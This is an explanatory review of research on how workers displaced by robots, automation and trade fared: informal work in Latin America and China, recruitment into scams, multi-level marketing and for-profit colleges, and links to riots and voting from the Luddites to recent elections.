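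The average district's exposure grew by 0.027 robots per thousand workers a year between 2004 and 2016. Compared with having no new robots, this raised the district's unemployment rate by 0.10 percentage points a year and the informal share of its wage workers by 0.23 points. Over twelve years, these effects add up to about 1.2 points for unemployment and 2.8 points for informality. They are surprisingly large given that Mexico had only 20,000 robots in 2016 and Brazil about 10,000. Brambilla and colleagues suggest that the measure may also capture other automation, such as software that firms bought at the same time.

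The robots mainly replaced formal wage jobs. Large firms can afford robots, and they employ most of their workers formally because inspectors are more likely to visit them. Informal and self-employed work seemed to grow in the exposed districts, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out chance. That uncertainty matters because the informal share of wage workers can rise without anyone taking an informal job. If 300 of a town's 1,000 wage workers are informal and 50 formal workers lose their jobs, the informal share rises from 30 to 31.6 percent even if all 50 stay unemployed.

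Workers under 36 were the most affected, while workers over 50 were hardly affected. People who had finished secondary school moved into informal work, while those with only primary education were more likely to become unemployed. Average pay seemed to fall, though the estimates are again imprecise. The clearest losses were among formal employees aged 36 to 49 and informal employees aged 50 to 65.

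Mexican workers can also lose jobs to robots in another country. Many work in maquiladoras, factories that assemble goods for export, mostly to the United States. Faber (2020), in *Robots and Reshoring*, measured how exposed each Mexican labour market was to American robots, using the number of robots in each US industry, how much that industry relied on imports from Mexico, and where Mexican export factories were in 1990. Faber estimates that by 2015 Mexico had about 270,000 fewer jobs than it would have had without American robots, slightly more than one for each robot. The losses came after 2000 and were greatest among machine operators with little education. Mexico's own robots had no consistent effect.

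If Faber is right, informal work did not absorb everyone. But Artuc, Christiaensen and Winkler (2019), in *Does Automation in Rich Countries Hurt Developing Ones?*, found that robots in the United States slowed Mexico's export growth without reducing wage employment there. They studied a shorter period than Faber did, 2004 to 2014, and measured exposure differently.

Diaz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Automation, Economic Shocks, and Infant Mortality*, found that low-skilled women lost jobs in the Mexican regions most exposed to American robots, and that many of them turned to self-employment. The paper found no significant losses among men, whereas Faber found that men lost more than women. Heavy losses among women are plausible because they held more than half of all maquiladora jobs in 1990, but the two results are hard to reconcile.

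### Longer hours and informal jobs in China

China has bought more industrial robots each year than any other country since 2013. Foxconn, which assembles iPhones, replaced more than 400,000 jobs with robots between 2012 and 2016, according to Giuntella, Lu and Wang's *How Do Workers Adjust to Robots?* (2024). They followed 7,098 people who had wage jobs outside farming in 2010, using the China Family Panel Studies, which surveys the same households every two years. They estimated each city's exposure to robots from its industries in 2000, much as Brambilla and colleagues did for Latin America.

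An increase of one standard deviation in robot exposure had these effects:

| Outcome | Change |
|---|---|
| Chance of having a job | 5.4 points lower |
| Chance of being unemployed | 4.3 points higher |
| Hourly pay of those still working | 8% lower |
| Monthly hours of those still working | 8% higher |
| Annual earnings of those still working | no clear change |

People who kept working made up for lower hourly pay by working longer hours, so their annual earnings alone would not show the loss. Older workers were more likely to leave the labour force, and some retired early. Workers with at least three years of college had no clear losses.

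Several other studies found that robots pushed Chinese workers into informal jobs. *Robots and Informal Employment* (Chen, Zhao and Zhao, 2022) found no change in the chance of having a job, but a higher chance that the job was informal. Less educated people became more likely to start a business out of necessity and less likely to have a formal job at a large company. *The impact of robots on informal employment* (Linghu, 2025) also found more informal work and no significant effect on unemployment.

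These results seem to contradict the rise in unemployment that Giuntella and colleagues found. This may be partly because they followed people who already had wage jobs, whereas a sample of all adults would include people who gained from new openings. All three studies use the same household survey, so their agreement on any point is weaker evidence than if they had used separate sources.

Lin's *Robots and Informal Employment in China* estimated that one more robot per thousand workers raised the informal share of employment by 1.16 percentage points. The increase came from people who had held formal jobs, not from newcomers to the labour market, and they tended to move out of manufacturing or into less routine work. Wives were more likely to take informal jobs if their husbands worked informally. Zhu, Li and Fu (2024) found that workers typically moved from formal jobs in industry to informal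 jobs in services, particularly if they were low-skilled or lived in smaller cities.

Robots may also have saved some Chinese jobs. *Can Robotization Save Jobs from Slowbalization?* (Ma, Yu and Zhang, 2025) found that areas that installed more robots lost fewer jobs when export growth slowed. *Automation Exposure, Occupational Mobility, and Income Inequality in China* (Niño Zarazúa and Wang, 2026) found lower incomes among people in routine occupations but higher incomes in provinces with more exposure to imported robots. A province can do well while its routine workers do badly, as in the German regions where new service jobs went to other people.

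### What happened after Brazil opened to trade

The robot studies cover at most about a decade of heavy adoption, and most do not show what displaced workers did first and what they did later. Brazil's trade opening had nothing to do with new technology, but research on it covers a longer period. Between 1990 and 1995 the government cut the average import tariff from about 30 percent to about 13 percent, which exposed industries in some regions to much more foreign competition than those in others. In a 2019 article in the *Journal of International Economics*, Rafael Dix-Carneiro and Brian Kovak compared regions using censuses and registered job records.

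In the 2000 census, the hardest-hit regions had lost formal jobs and had more people without work than other regions. By 2010 they had more informal workers, and the employment gap had largely closed. Many people seem to have spent years out of work before settling for an unregistered job. However, the censuses compare regions rather than individuals, so some of the informal workers of 2010 may have been newcomers. The job records follow individuals and show that workers in the hardest-hit regions spent less time in formal jobs. They don't show what those workers did instead.

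The order of events is probably the same for robots, because robots and cheaper imports both suddenly reduce a region's need for formal factory workers, most of whom don't move away. Brambilla and colleagues point to similar increases in informal work after Argentina and Chile opened to trade. The size of the losses may differ, because cheaper imports shrink a region's factories, whereas a factory that buys robots may grow and create other jobs nearby.

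### A cushion or a trap?

Informal work can keep displaced workers earning until they find something better, but it can also trap them in jobs with low pay and no insurance. Whether it helps them depends on what they would have done otherwise. For someone with no savings or benefits, the alternative to selling food on the street may be no income at all.

The best evidence that informal work cushions job loss also comes from Brazil's trade opening. In a 2022 article in the *Economic Journal*, Vladimir Ponczek and Gabriel Ulyssea compared regions where labour inspectors enforced the law strictly with regions where they did not. Where enforcement was weak, informality grew more, but total employment fell less and fewer formal plants disappeared. The differences were concentrated among low-skilled workers.

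Informal work cushions job loss, but it pays less. In 2004, average informal wages were about half of formal wages in Argentina and Brazil, and about 60 percent in Mexico. These gaps overstate what a particular worker loses by moving to informal work, because informal workers tend to have less education. In all three countries, self-employed people earned more than informal employees.

Losing health insurance can be more serious than losing pay. In Mexico, formal employees get health care through their jobs, and Diaz-Gutierrez found that women in regions exposed to American robots became less likely to have this coverage. An average increase in exposure raised infant mortality by 0.17 to 0.19 deaths per thousand births, or a little over 1 percent. The increase was concentrated among infants whose mothers had no health insurance. A government scheme already covered many people without formal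 jobs, but it required some payments, and many patients turned to private doctors because of long waits.

How long people stay in informal work is less clear. Zhu and colleagues found that robots in China pushed workers from formal to informal jobs and had no effect on moves in the other direction, which fits the idea that informal work is hard to leave. In Brazil, most displaced workers eventually returned to registered jobs, so their informal work was often temporary. However, those workers had spent at least three years in a formal job, which is unusually long in Brazil, and others may have had more trouble returning.

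Informal work supports displaced workers less well when it becomes crowded, as it did for gig drivers in China. A Chinese think tank estimated that 320 million people would be in flexible employment in 2026, up from 280 million in 2025, according to a 2026 news story carried by the American radio station WDEZ. This category covers anyone without a permanent full-time contract, including some well-paid freelancers. A Beijing driver in the story worked from 7 a.m. until nearly midnight to earn about 6,000 yuan ($885) a month. Semafor reported in June 2026 that the number of ride-hailing drivers in China was falling, and that experts doubted the gig economy could take in many more people.

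Stricter enforcement of registration rules would protect workers whose employers could afford to register them, but put others out of work. Brazil's 2009 law instead made registration cheap enough for people to insure themselves. They qualify for maternity pay after 10 months and sickness benefit after 12, but for an ordinary pension only after 15 years, when a welder displaced at 55 would be 70.

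## Did displaced workers end up in predatory schemes?

Some displaced workers almost certainly joined predatory schemes, but nobody has counted them. Someone whose wages have just stopped is an obvious target. There is some evidence on whether schemes sought out people who were short of work, and plenty on how much members lost. There is hardly any on whether displaced workers joined more often than others, and no published study appears to have linked technological displacement to recruitment.

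### What multi-level marketing pays

A multi-level marketing company sells products such as cosmetics or vitamins through members, whom it usually treats as independent contractors. Members can resell the products at a higher price or earn commission on sales. They also earn commission on what their recruits buy, and often on what those recruits' recruits buy. Selling goods was already a fallback for displaced workers in the 1920s, when one machinist sold hosiery for a mail-order house, but these companies also reward members for bringing in other sellers.

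This invented example shows why most members earn little. Each member buys $100 of products a month and earns 10 percent of what their own recruits buy, plus 5 percent of what those recruits' recruits buy. The founder recruits five people, each of them recruits five more, and this continues until there are six levels, counting the founder, and 3,906 members. The 3,125 people at the bottom, 80 percent of the total, have no recruits and earn nothing. The 625 people above them earn $50 a month each, half of what they spend. The remaining 156 people, or 4 percent, come out ahead. A seventh level would put the 625 in profit, but it would require 15,625 more members, and 96 percent of the larger group would still lose money. Members can earn more by selling to people outside the network, so their earnings depend heavily on how many outsiders want the product.

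Actual payments are similarly lopsided. Hudson, Dickey and colleagues (2024) reviewed 70 documents in which multi-level marketing companies describe what their members receive, for a US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) staff report, *Multi-Level Marketing Income Disclosure Statements*. Most of the documents left out people who had received little or nothing, and most ignored members' expenses. Only 27 gave enough information to calculate the share of members the company had paid nothing. That share ranged from 3.6 to 90 percent and was above half at 17 of these companies.

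For 33 companies, the staff could estimate what share of members received $1,000 or less in a year. That share was more than half at 32 of them and at least three-quarters at 19. The table shows one company's payments to its American "coaches" in 2021.

| Received from the company in the year | Share of coaches |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 19.8% |
| Up to $1,000 | 41.0% |
| $1,000 to $10,000 | 27.4% |
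| $10,000 to $30,000 | 7.0% |
| More than $30,000 | 4.9% |

This was one of the better companies. At least 25 of the other 32 had a larger share of members on $1,000 or less.

Members who received low payments were not necessarily disappointed. The Direct Selling Association, which represents the industry, counted 14.6 million American members in 2022 but says 7.9 million of them only wanted a discount on products for themselves. Hudson and colleagues note that the association does not explain how it knows this. Most members who try to earn money work part-time, and nine of the 33 companies left some or all of the profit from reselling products out of their payment figures. But a 2018 survey cited by the staff found median earnings of 67 cents an hour before expenses, and nearly half of participants in another survey reported losing money, so few displaced workers could replace a wage this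 way.

Recently displaced workers must be a minority of the association's 14.6 million members, because the latest official survey found only 3.3 million long-tenured displaced workers. They could still have joined at an unusually high rate, but the companies' statements do not cover members' previous jobs.

### Job scams

In a job scam, criminals pose as recruiters and offer work to get an applicant's money or personal information. The table compares the losses from these scams that Americans reported to the FTC with the annual unemployment rate from the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The loss figures for 2020 to 2023 come from the FTC (2024), and the 2024 figure comes from a later FTC release.

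| Year | Reported losses to job scams | Unemployment rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $90 million | 8.1% |
| 2021 | $131 million | 5.3% |
| 2022 | $179 million | 3.6% |
| 2023 | $286 million | 3.6% |
| 2024 | $501 million | 4.0% |

Losses were lowest in the year when the most people were out of work. The growing number of scams, helped by cheap mass messaging and cryptocurrency payments, probably explains much more of the increase in losses than layoffs do.

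The FTC (2025) later put the 2024 total slightly higher, at over $513 million from more than 105,000 reports, nearly three times as many as in 2020. In the first half of 2025, losses were almost $300 million and the number of reports was up 19 percent from a year before (Merritt, 2025, *FTC data confirms job offer text scams are 4 times more common*). In the last quarter, the FTC received 25,002 reports in a wider category that includes business opportunities, with total losses of $150.4 million and a median loss of $2,000, according to the television station KJRH.

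Gallup's *United States of Scams* (2026), a survey of 5,173 adults, found that only 13 percent of scams in 2025 came to the attention of the FTC or federal law enforcement. It estimated total losses to scams of every kind at $68 billion, more than four times what people reported to the FTC. Lower-income adults were more likely to be victims, which fits the idea that people short of money are more exposed, but many lower-income adults have not lost a job.

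### A task scam from the victim's side

Much of the recent growth comes from task scams, in which the victim appears to earn money by doing simple work online. The FTC estimated from samples of complaints that about 20,000 people reported one in the first half of 2024, compared with about 5,000 in all of 2023. *Anansi* (Pitumpe and Rahmati, 2026) describes how the scams work, based on conversations between scammers and software that posed as a job seeker.

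The victim gets a text message from someone who claims to have found the victim's CV on Indeed or LinkedIn. It offers $250 to $500 a day for about an hour of remote work. A supposed human resources officer asks about the victim's background and may send a business licence. A "trainer" on WhatsApp or Telegram then spends up to an hour showing the victim how to use a website that looks like a real company's. The work is to rate products or like videos, usually in sets of up to 40, and the site shows the victim's commission growing with every click.

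When the victim tries to withdraw this money, the site requires a deposit in cryptocurrency to bring the account up to a minimum balance. The scammers return the first small deposits with a profit. They then ask for larger amounts over weeks or months, typically $100, then $300, then $800 or more. They may invite hesitant victims to a group chat where fake colleagues describe their success. After one last large payment, the scammers blame a technical fault or block the victim.

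In this illustration, the first three deposits follow Pitumpe and Rahmati's description and the other amounts are invented.

| Stage | Victim pays | Victim gets back | Victim's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| First tasks | $0 | $0 | even |
| First deposit | $100 | $150 | $50 ahead |
| Second deposit | $300 | $400 | $150 ahead |
| Third deposit | $800 | $0 | $650 behind |
| Payment to "release" the balance | $2,500 | $0 | $3,150 behind |

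By the third request, the victim has already received two payments from what looks like an employer. By the last request, the site may show a balance of several thousand dollars, so refusing to pay feels like giving up wages. Kati Daffan, an FTC official, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that most people who lose money to scammers are "behaving pretty rationally". A loss of $3,150 is more than three weeks' pay for someone who used to earn $50,000 a year.

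### Did scammers look for people out of work?

Some scammers target job seekers. *Job scams are getting more sophisticated, and they're costing Americans millions* (Munis, 2026) describes Vanessa Goodman, a technology sales and marketing worker near Houston, who added an "open to work" hashtag to a LinkedIn post. People posing as recruiters from Microsoft and another company soon contacted her. They sent an offer letter, then asked her to pay $800 for supporting documents and promised to reimburse her. She had already realised it was a scam and did not lose the money.

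Other scammers seem to message anyone. When Pitumpe and Rahmati's software answered messages that scammers had sent to other people, the scammers carried on as if they had written to it first, so they evidently kept no list of whom they had contacted. Pitumpe and Rahmati write that scammers often target unemployed people, but they did not measure this. Mass messaging could still catch more job seekers than other people, because people with secure jobs have less reason to answer.

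Geographical evidence linking unemployment to job scams is weak. SmartAsset (2026), a financial advice company, found that Nevada had the highest unemployment rate in 2025 and the most job-scam reports per person, about 502 per million residents. The six states with the fewest reports per person all had unemployment well below the national average. But reports rose in every state, and the biggest increase, 85 percent, was in South Dakota, which had only 194 reports. State totals can't show whether the unemployed are more likely to fall for a scam or residents of some states are more likely to report one.

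The head of a digital forensics company warns in Florida Daily (2026) that mass layoffs create ideal conditions for scammers because anxious people answer recruiters they would normally ignore. This is plausible, but he does not compare laid-off workers with anyone else.

### For-profit colleges

The link between scarce jobs and enrolment is much better established for American for-profit colleges. Degree-granting for-profit colleges had about 450,000 students in 2000 and about 2 million in 2010, just after the Great Recession. By the end of the 2010s, enrolment had fallen by about half. The recession cannot explain all of the growth, which began well before it, and some of the later decline came from scandals, closures and tighter rules.

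In work first published in 2018, the economists Luis Armona, Rajashri Chakrabarti and Michael Lovenheim compared areas that had similar falls in demand for labour but had started with different numbers of for-profit colleges. The same fall in demand led more people to enrol in for-profit colleges in areas that already had more of these colleges. Four-year students who enrolled for this reason borrowed more, defaulted more often and did worse in the job market. The study covers students in general, so it doesn't show how many of them had lost a job.

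Some colleges sought out people without work. In 2012, a Senate committee published a training document from Vatterott, a chain of trade colleges, that listed the unemployed among the people the chain served. The committee also found that the companies it examined spent more on marketing and recruitment than on teaching.

In a 2012 article in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, David Deming, Claudia Goldin and Lawrence Katz found that for-profit colleges enrolled more older, poorer and minority students than other colleges did. The for-profit colleges were better at getting students through short courses, but six years after starting, their students were more likely to be unemployed, and earned less, than similar students from other colleges.

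For-profit colleges also charged far more than public two-year colleges, with published tuition averaging about $13,900 a year compared with $2,700 in 2010–11, according to the College Board. The Institute for College Access & Success, an advocacy group, found that 88 percent of people who completed a bachelor's degree at a for-profit college in 2012 had borrowed, and those borrowers owed an average of $39,950. Among bachelor's graduates of public colleges, 66 percent had borrowed, and they owed an average of $25,550.

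Many people who borrowed to attend for-profit colleges earned little afterwards. In a 2015 Brookings paper, Adam Looney and Constantine Yannelis linked federal loan records to tax data and found that 21 percent of for-profit borrowers who left college in 2011 had no job in 2013. Half of those with work earned less than about $20,900. Stephanie Cellini and Nicholas Turner compared students in short certificate courses at for-profit colleges with similar students at public ones. The for-profit students were 1.5 percentage points less likely to be working, and those with jobs earned 11 percent less.

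Most of this evidence shows poor value rather than fraud. A college offers poor value if it teaches the course it advertised but charges five times what the public college nearby does, while lying about how many graduates find jobs is fraud. In 2015 the Department of Education fined Corinthian Colleges, a large for-profit chain, nearly $30 million for misstating job placement rates, and in 2022 it cancelled $5.8 billion in loans owed by 560,000 former students. A multi-level marketing company is an illegal pyramid scheme if it pays members mainly for recruiting rather than for sales to real customers, but many legal companies pay most of their members very little. Task scams are always fraud, because the job does not exist.

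Unlike a fake job, which benefits only the scammer, poor-value training can still help some displaced workers. In a 2016 experiment, Deming and colleagues sent employers made-up CVs. For business jobs, CVs with an online for-profit degree drew 22 percent fewer replies than those with a degree from a public college with easy admission. In health care, for-profit qualifications did worse only when the job did not require an occupational licence or similar outside proof of skill.

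### Albania's pyramid schemes

Albania had by far the largest schemes relative to its economy, but technology was not the cause. Its communist system collapsed at the start of the 1990s. Output fell by more than a third, state factories closed, and hundreds of thousands of people emigrated. The money they sent home gave families savings, but the banks worked badly, so companies took deposits instead, offering high interest. Some of them had no real investments.

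Christopher Jarvis, an International Monetary Fund economist, wrote in *Finance & Development* in 2000 that the companies were paying 4 or 5 percent a month in early 1996. They raised their rates to compete for deposits, and by autumn one was offering 30 percent a month. At that rate, a company owes 23 times the original deposit after a year if the saver leaves the money in. Without other profits, it can pay only with new savers' money, so it fails as soon as deposits stop growing fast enough. People sold houses and livestock to invest. About two-thirds of the population put money in, and the companies' debts reached nearly half of the country's annual output.

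The schemes began to fail in November 1996, and rioting broke out in January 1997 as more of them stopped paying. The government had done little to stop the schemes, and protesters blamed it for their losses. By March it had lost control of the south. Soldiers and police deserted, and crowds looted about a million weapons from army depots. Around 2,000 people died. The government resigned, an Italian-led force arrived in April to protect aid deliveries, and the ruling party lost the election in June.

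Albania's schemes provide little evidence on whether displaced workers are especially easy to recruit. Two-thirds of the population invested, so no group could have been more than one and a half times as likely to invest as the average person. The timing is more informative, since the schemes grew fastest after several years of recovery, when families had savings again. A scheme that depends on deposits needs people with cash, so a worker who has just received severance pay may be a better target than someone who has been unemployed for years.

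### Linking layoffs to schemes

To find out whether displaced workers join predatory schemes more often than others, researchers would need to match layoff records with lists of members or victims. State payroll records could identify the layoffs. Membership lists are harder to get, but when an American court shuts down a pyramid scheme, it often appoints a receiver, who takes over the company's files. Researchers could count how many displaced workers and how many people in a comparison group were on the lists in those files. They could use tax forms to study companies still in business, as researchers have for gig platforms, but the forms would miss many members who earned nothing.

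If 1 percent of comparison workers joined a scheme in a year and displacement doubled that rate, a study would usually need only about 2,300 people in each group to detect the difference. Isolating the effect of technology would take a larger sample, because the researchers would also have to compare people from shrinking occupations, such as file clerks, with people whose employers had closed for other reasons.

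A study of job scams could use complaints to the FTC instead of membership lists, but victims who complain may not be typical of all victims. A laid-off worker who loses $2,000 may be more likely to report it than someone with a salary, because the money matters more. Researchers would therefore also have to survey laid-off and salaried workers about losses they never reported.

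## When did displacement lead to unrest or political change?

Workers who lose a trade to a machine can wreck the machine, vote for someone who promises change, stop voting, or join a revolt that brings down the government. English crowds attacked machines repeatedly between the 1760s and the 1830s, and historians can count the attacks. The research on voting mostly covers the years since 1990. Most studies of riots and elections compare places rather than individuals, so they can show that rioting or voting differed in parishes or counties with more machines, but not that the displaced workers were the ones who rioted or changed their vote.

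### The Luddites

Sawyers burned down a mechanical sawmill at Limehouse, near London, in 1768, and crowds in Lancashire wrecked spinning machines in 1779. The Luddite risings of 1811 to 1813, named after the mythical leader Ned Ludd, were bigger and better organised, and involved textile workers with different grievances. Stocking knitters around Nottingham broke knitting frames, a type of machine already two centuries old, because employers were using them to make cheap stockings and paying less than the customary rate. In Yorkshire the attackers were croppers, who trimmed the surface of woollen cloth with heavy shears, and they attacked machines that did the same job. Lancashire crowds attacked mills with power looms in 1812, when food was also very expensive.

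Only the croppers were clearly displaced. The knitters complained about pay, and by 1812 hand weavers had lost more from falling pay rates than from the few power looms then in use.

The Luddites did not stop the machines from spreading. Parliament made frame breaking a hanging offence, and 17 men were hanged at York in January 1813. Frey, Berger and Chen (2018), in *Political machinery*, an article mainly about the 2016 American election, report that the government sent 12,000 troops against the Luddites, a larger army than Wellington took to Iberia in 1808 to fight the French.

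### Threshing machines and the Swing riots

Much better evidence that machines caused unrest comes from English farms in 1830. Labourers could earn up to half of their winter income by beating wheat with a flail to separate the grain from its husks. A horse-powered threshing machine let one worker do about five times as much. In August 1830 labourers in Kent began breaking these machines, and the unrest spread to 45 counties, with more than 3,000 cases of arson, looting, machine breaking and attacks on the authorities. Threatening letters to farmers were often signed "Captain Swing".

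No list existed of which parishes had threshing machines, so Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, searched nearly 119,000 issues of 60 regional newspapers for the phrase "threshing machine". It appeared when a farm with a machine was for sale or to let, and when manufacturers named their customers in advertisements. Surveys by the Board of Agriculture added more cases. Together, these sources gave evidence of a machine in about 5 percent of 9,674 parishes.

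Riots broke out in 26.1 percent of the parishes with a recorded machine and 13.6 percent of the others. The true gap was probably wider, because many parishes with no recorded machine must have had one. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, only 36 of which had ever advertised one. By the same figures, about nine in ten of the parishes that rioted had no machine on record.

A simple comparison can also mislead because farmers who feared a riot may have decided not to buy a machine. Caprettini and Voth avoided this problem by using a soil map. Early threshing machines were profitable only for wheat, and British farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay. The parishes with the heaviest soil had about half as many machines as those with the lightest, for reasons unrelated to the labourers' mood. The heavy-soil parishes also had far fewer riots from 1830 to 1832, although they had been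 no calmer before.

The soil test is good evidence that the machines caused riots but poor evidence of how many. It estimates that each recorded machine led to more than six extra riots. With about 600 recorded machines, that would make some 3,800 riots, but only about 3,000 happened. The estimate is probably too high because newspapers missed several machines for each one they mentioned, and it is also rough.

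The link between machines and riots was weaker where other work was nearby. Caprettini and Voth measured how far each parish was from the nearest of 15 manufacturing centres. In the closer half, the link was only a third as strong as in the more distant half. They suggest that labourers near a mill town could leave instead of protesting. Farmers near the northern towns also had to pay more to keep their workers, so labourers there may have had less to be angry about even if they stayed. The link was stronger where landowners had enclosed more of the common land, on which poor families had kept a cow or a few sheep. These comparisons don't use the soil test, so they are only suggestive.

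Some of the labourers may already have lost another trade. Frey and colleagues cite research on Northamptonshire, where factory competition ruined the local worsted cloth industry and former weavers crowded into farm work for decades. These workers could then lose their winter work to threshing machines.

The machines were one cause among several. The harvest was poor, news had arrived of revolutions in France and Belgium, and parishes closer to the first riots were more likely to have their own. Courts passed 252 death sentences. The government carried out 19 of them and transported hundreds of other people to Australia. Even so, the labourers may have achieved more than the Luddites. The historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé, who wrote the standard account, argued that many farmers were slow to bring the machines back.

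### Weavers and the Chartists

Handloom weavers smashed power looms in 1826, but their later protest was mostly political. Chartism, a mass movement active from 1838 to 1848, demanded the vote for all men, secret ballots and annual elections. More than three million people signed its second petition, in 1842. Weavers in Lancashire, the West Riding of Yorkshire and Scotland supported it in large numbers, and weaving was one of the most common trades among its local organisers. The historian Asa Briggs argued in 1959 that Chartism was strongest in old centres of declining industry and in new towns that depended on a single industry.

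This shows that weavers took part, but not that power looms were the reason. Shoemakers were also prominent, though their trade was not yet mechanised, and factory workers led the great strikes of 1842. A man recorded as a weaver might have worked a power loom himself. Support also peaked in years of bad trade, when people in most occupations were short of work.

The Chartists asked for the vote rather than a ban on machines. The historian Gareth Stedman Jones argued in 1983 that they blamed their poverty on a Parliament that excluded them, and that historians had been too quick to treat the movement as an expression of economic distress. Parliament rejected the petitions of 1839 and 1842, and the movement faded after a third in 1848, by which time the cotton hand weavers had nearly disappeared.

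### Robots and the 2016 American election

Later generations of workers could vote, and economists have looked for the effects of machines in election results. Frey and colleagues asked whether places where industrial robots spread faster between 2011 and 2015 moved further towards Donald Trump. They estimated each area's exposure to robots from its mix of industries, as Brambilla and colleagues did for Latin America. They then compared that exposure with the change in the Republican share of the two-party vote between 2012 and 2016 in 3,108 counties.

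A county at the 25th percentile for robot growth gained 0.33 robots per thousand workers, and one at the 75th percentile gained 0.99. The Republican vote share rose 1.3 points more in the second county. Adjusting for education, race, age, industry, Chinese imports and state reduced the difference to about 0.4 points. The Republican share rose 5.9 points on average, so most of the swing to Trump was unrelated to robots on this measure.

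Local booms and slumps could affect both robot purchases and votes, so Frey and colleagues also predicted each area's exposure to robots from the industries it had in 1980. This raised the estimate to about 0.9 points. Using that estimate, they calculated that if robots had hardly increased, Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania, and therefore the election, though her margin in Pennsylvania would have been only a hundredth of a point.

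The conclusion depends on which estimate is used. Scaling the same calculation down to the 0.4-point estimate flips only Michigan, and Trump still wins with 290 electoral votes. A version that used European robot purchases to predict American ones failed completely once it allowed for differences between states. Trump barely mentioned technology in his campaign, so any displaced workers he won over were not voting on robots specifically. The robot counts also leave out software, so the result excludes workers such as typists who lost their jobs to computer programs.

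### Robots and the radical right in Europe

County results can't show who changed their vote. Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021), in *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*, used surveys of individuals in Western Europe between the late 1990s and 2016. For each person, they estimated which occupations someone of that age, sex and education would probably have had in that region before robots spread, how easily machines could do those jobs, and how fast the country was installing robots at the time. A person's current job alone could be misleading, because someone who had lost factory work to a robot might now be driving a van and would appear safe.

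People at the 75th percentile of exposure to automation were 3.5 percentage points more likely to vote for a radical-right party than people at the 25th, according to Bocconi University in Milan. This is a large difference, since average support for such parties in the data was about 5 percent. In northern France in 2002, the gap between the most and least exposed people was as much as 6.5 points. More exposed people were also less likely to have a permanent contract and less satisfied with democracy.

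The result held after the researchers adjusted for hostility to immigration, traditional values and worry about social status. But they predicted exposure from each person's background, and much of that prediction reflects schooling. Less educated Europeans may have moved towards the radical right for reasons the survey questions didn't capture. The study also doesn't show whether the exposed voters had lost a job or only feared losing one.

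### Import competition as a comparison

Trade is the best-studied cause of lost factory jobs other than technology. *Importing Political Polarization?* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2020) measured how exposed each part of the United States was to the growth in Chinese imports. Between 2000 and 2008, the Republican share of the presidential vote rose about 0.9 percentage points more in counties with high exposure than in counties with low exposure. By 2016 the gap was about 1 point. Neither estimate quite reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance.

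| Study | Cause | Whom it compares | Difference between low and high exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frey and colleagues | Robots | US counties, 2012–2016 | 0.4 to 1.3 points more Republican |
| Anelli and colleagues | Robots | Individuals in Western Europe | 3.5 points more for the radical right |
| Autor and colleagues | Chinese imports, not technology | US counties, 2000–2016 | about 1 point more Republican |

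Exposure to trade made the election of a conservative Republican to Congress more likely in mostly white counties, but it helped liberal Democrats in counties where white people were a minority. Moderate Democrats lost in both. This suggests that people's political response to job losses depends on their community and on the politicians who offer an explanation. The evidence on presidential votes is also mixed. Another group, led by Yi Che, found that areas more exposed to Chinese trade moved away from Republican presidential candidates between 1992 and 2008.

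The political effects of trade are also an imperfect guide to those of new technology. Autor and colleagues note that imports hit a limited set of factory towns, while new technology also affected office workers in rich cities. Voters may notice losses less when they are spread so widely.

Autor and colleagues had earlier calculated that halving the growth in Chinese imports would have given Clinton Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania, the same three states whose results Frey and colleagues attributed to robots. Both could be right, because Trump won those states by fewer than 78,000 votes in total, a margin so small that almost any influence worth a fraction of a percentage point can look decisive.

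### Is it worse to lose the job or to fear losing it?

Workers who keep a threatened job may be more likely to turn to the radical right than workers who lose one. In *The Declining Middle*, Kurer (2020) followed people over time in Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom who began in routine work, which still accounted for a quarter to 30 percent of jobs in rich democracies. Some stayed in routine work and others left. The two groups differed from the start, so he weighted the data to make their earlier circumstances similar.

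Support for right-wing populist parties came mainly from people who stayed in routine work. In a 2017 version of the study, Kurer reported that this support faded once people left such work, whether they moved up or down. His explanation is that people who remain in a shrinking occupation see others overtaking them and worry about their place in society, which makes nostalgic and socially conservative parties attractive. He adds that people who lose their jobs have more pressing economic needs.

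Other research on Europe fits this account. *Dualization and electoral realignment* (Häusermann 2019) argues that unemployment and insecure contracts are most common among service workers, who mostly don't vote, while right-wing populists draw on skilled and routine factory workers, most of whom still have fairly secure jobs. A paper summarised by IFOW, a British institute that studies the future of work, similarly concluded that routine workers who were just about managing were drawn to the radical right, while those already in hardship were more apathetic.

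Two studies of layoffs in general did link job loss to political change. In *Trust we lost*, Kellermann studied East Germans who lost their jobs in the early 1990s, when a government agency called the Treuhand privatised the state's firms. In later years they were more likely than other East Germans to prefer a radical party. The shock was extreme, because jobs were disappearing across the whole economy while the political system was also changing.

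In Sweden, each layoff notice to a low-skilled native-born worker added between 0.17 and 0.45 votes for the radical-right Sweden Democrats, according to *Economic Distress and Support for Radical Right Parties*. It seems likely that some colleagues and neighbours who still had jobs also switched to the party, out of fear of losing them, because otherwise between a sixth and nearly half of the people given notice would have had to switch. In the same study, low-skilled people who thought they might lose their jobs were more likely to vote for the party, while high-skilled people with the same worry were less likely to.

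Losing a job can affect a person's vote more than fear of losing one, yet have less effect on an election. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40 of 1,000 routine workers lose their jobs in a year and another 300 become afraid of losing theirs. If displacement changes one vote in ten and fear changes one in 20, displacement has twice the effect on each person but changes only 4 votes, while fear changes 15. Since most routine occupations shrank slowly, there were always many more worried workers than displaced ones. Kurer makes the stronger claim that fear also affects each person more. That is plausible for right-wing populist voting in three rich countries, but East Germany is a reason not to extend it to mass layoffs.

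Fear of automation seems to change few political opinions. In a 2022 conference paper, the political scientist Baobao Zhang reported three survey experiments in which she told American workers how much automation threatened jobs. They believed her, but their views on welfare, immigration and trade hardly moved. A short survey message, though, has a much weaker effect than seeing a colleague lose a job.

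### Do displaced workers stop voting?

Grøtting compared the same individuals at different elections and found that they were more likely to vote when they were unemployed than when they were not. Among the young, the effect was still there two years after a spell without work. Unemployed people vote less than people with jobs overall, but people at high risk of unemployment tend to be younger and less educated, and might not have voted even if they had jobs.

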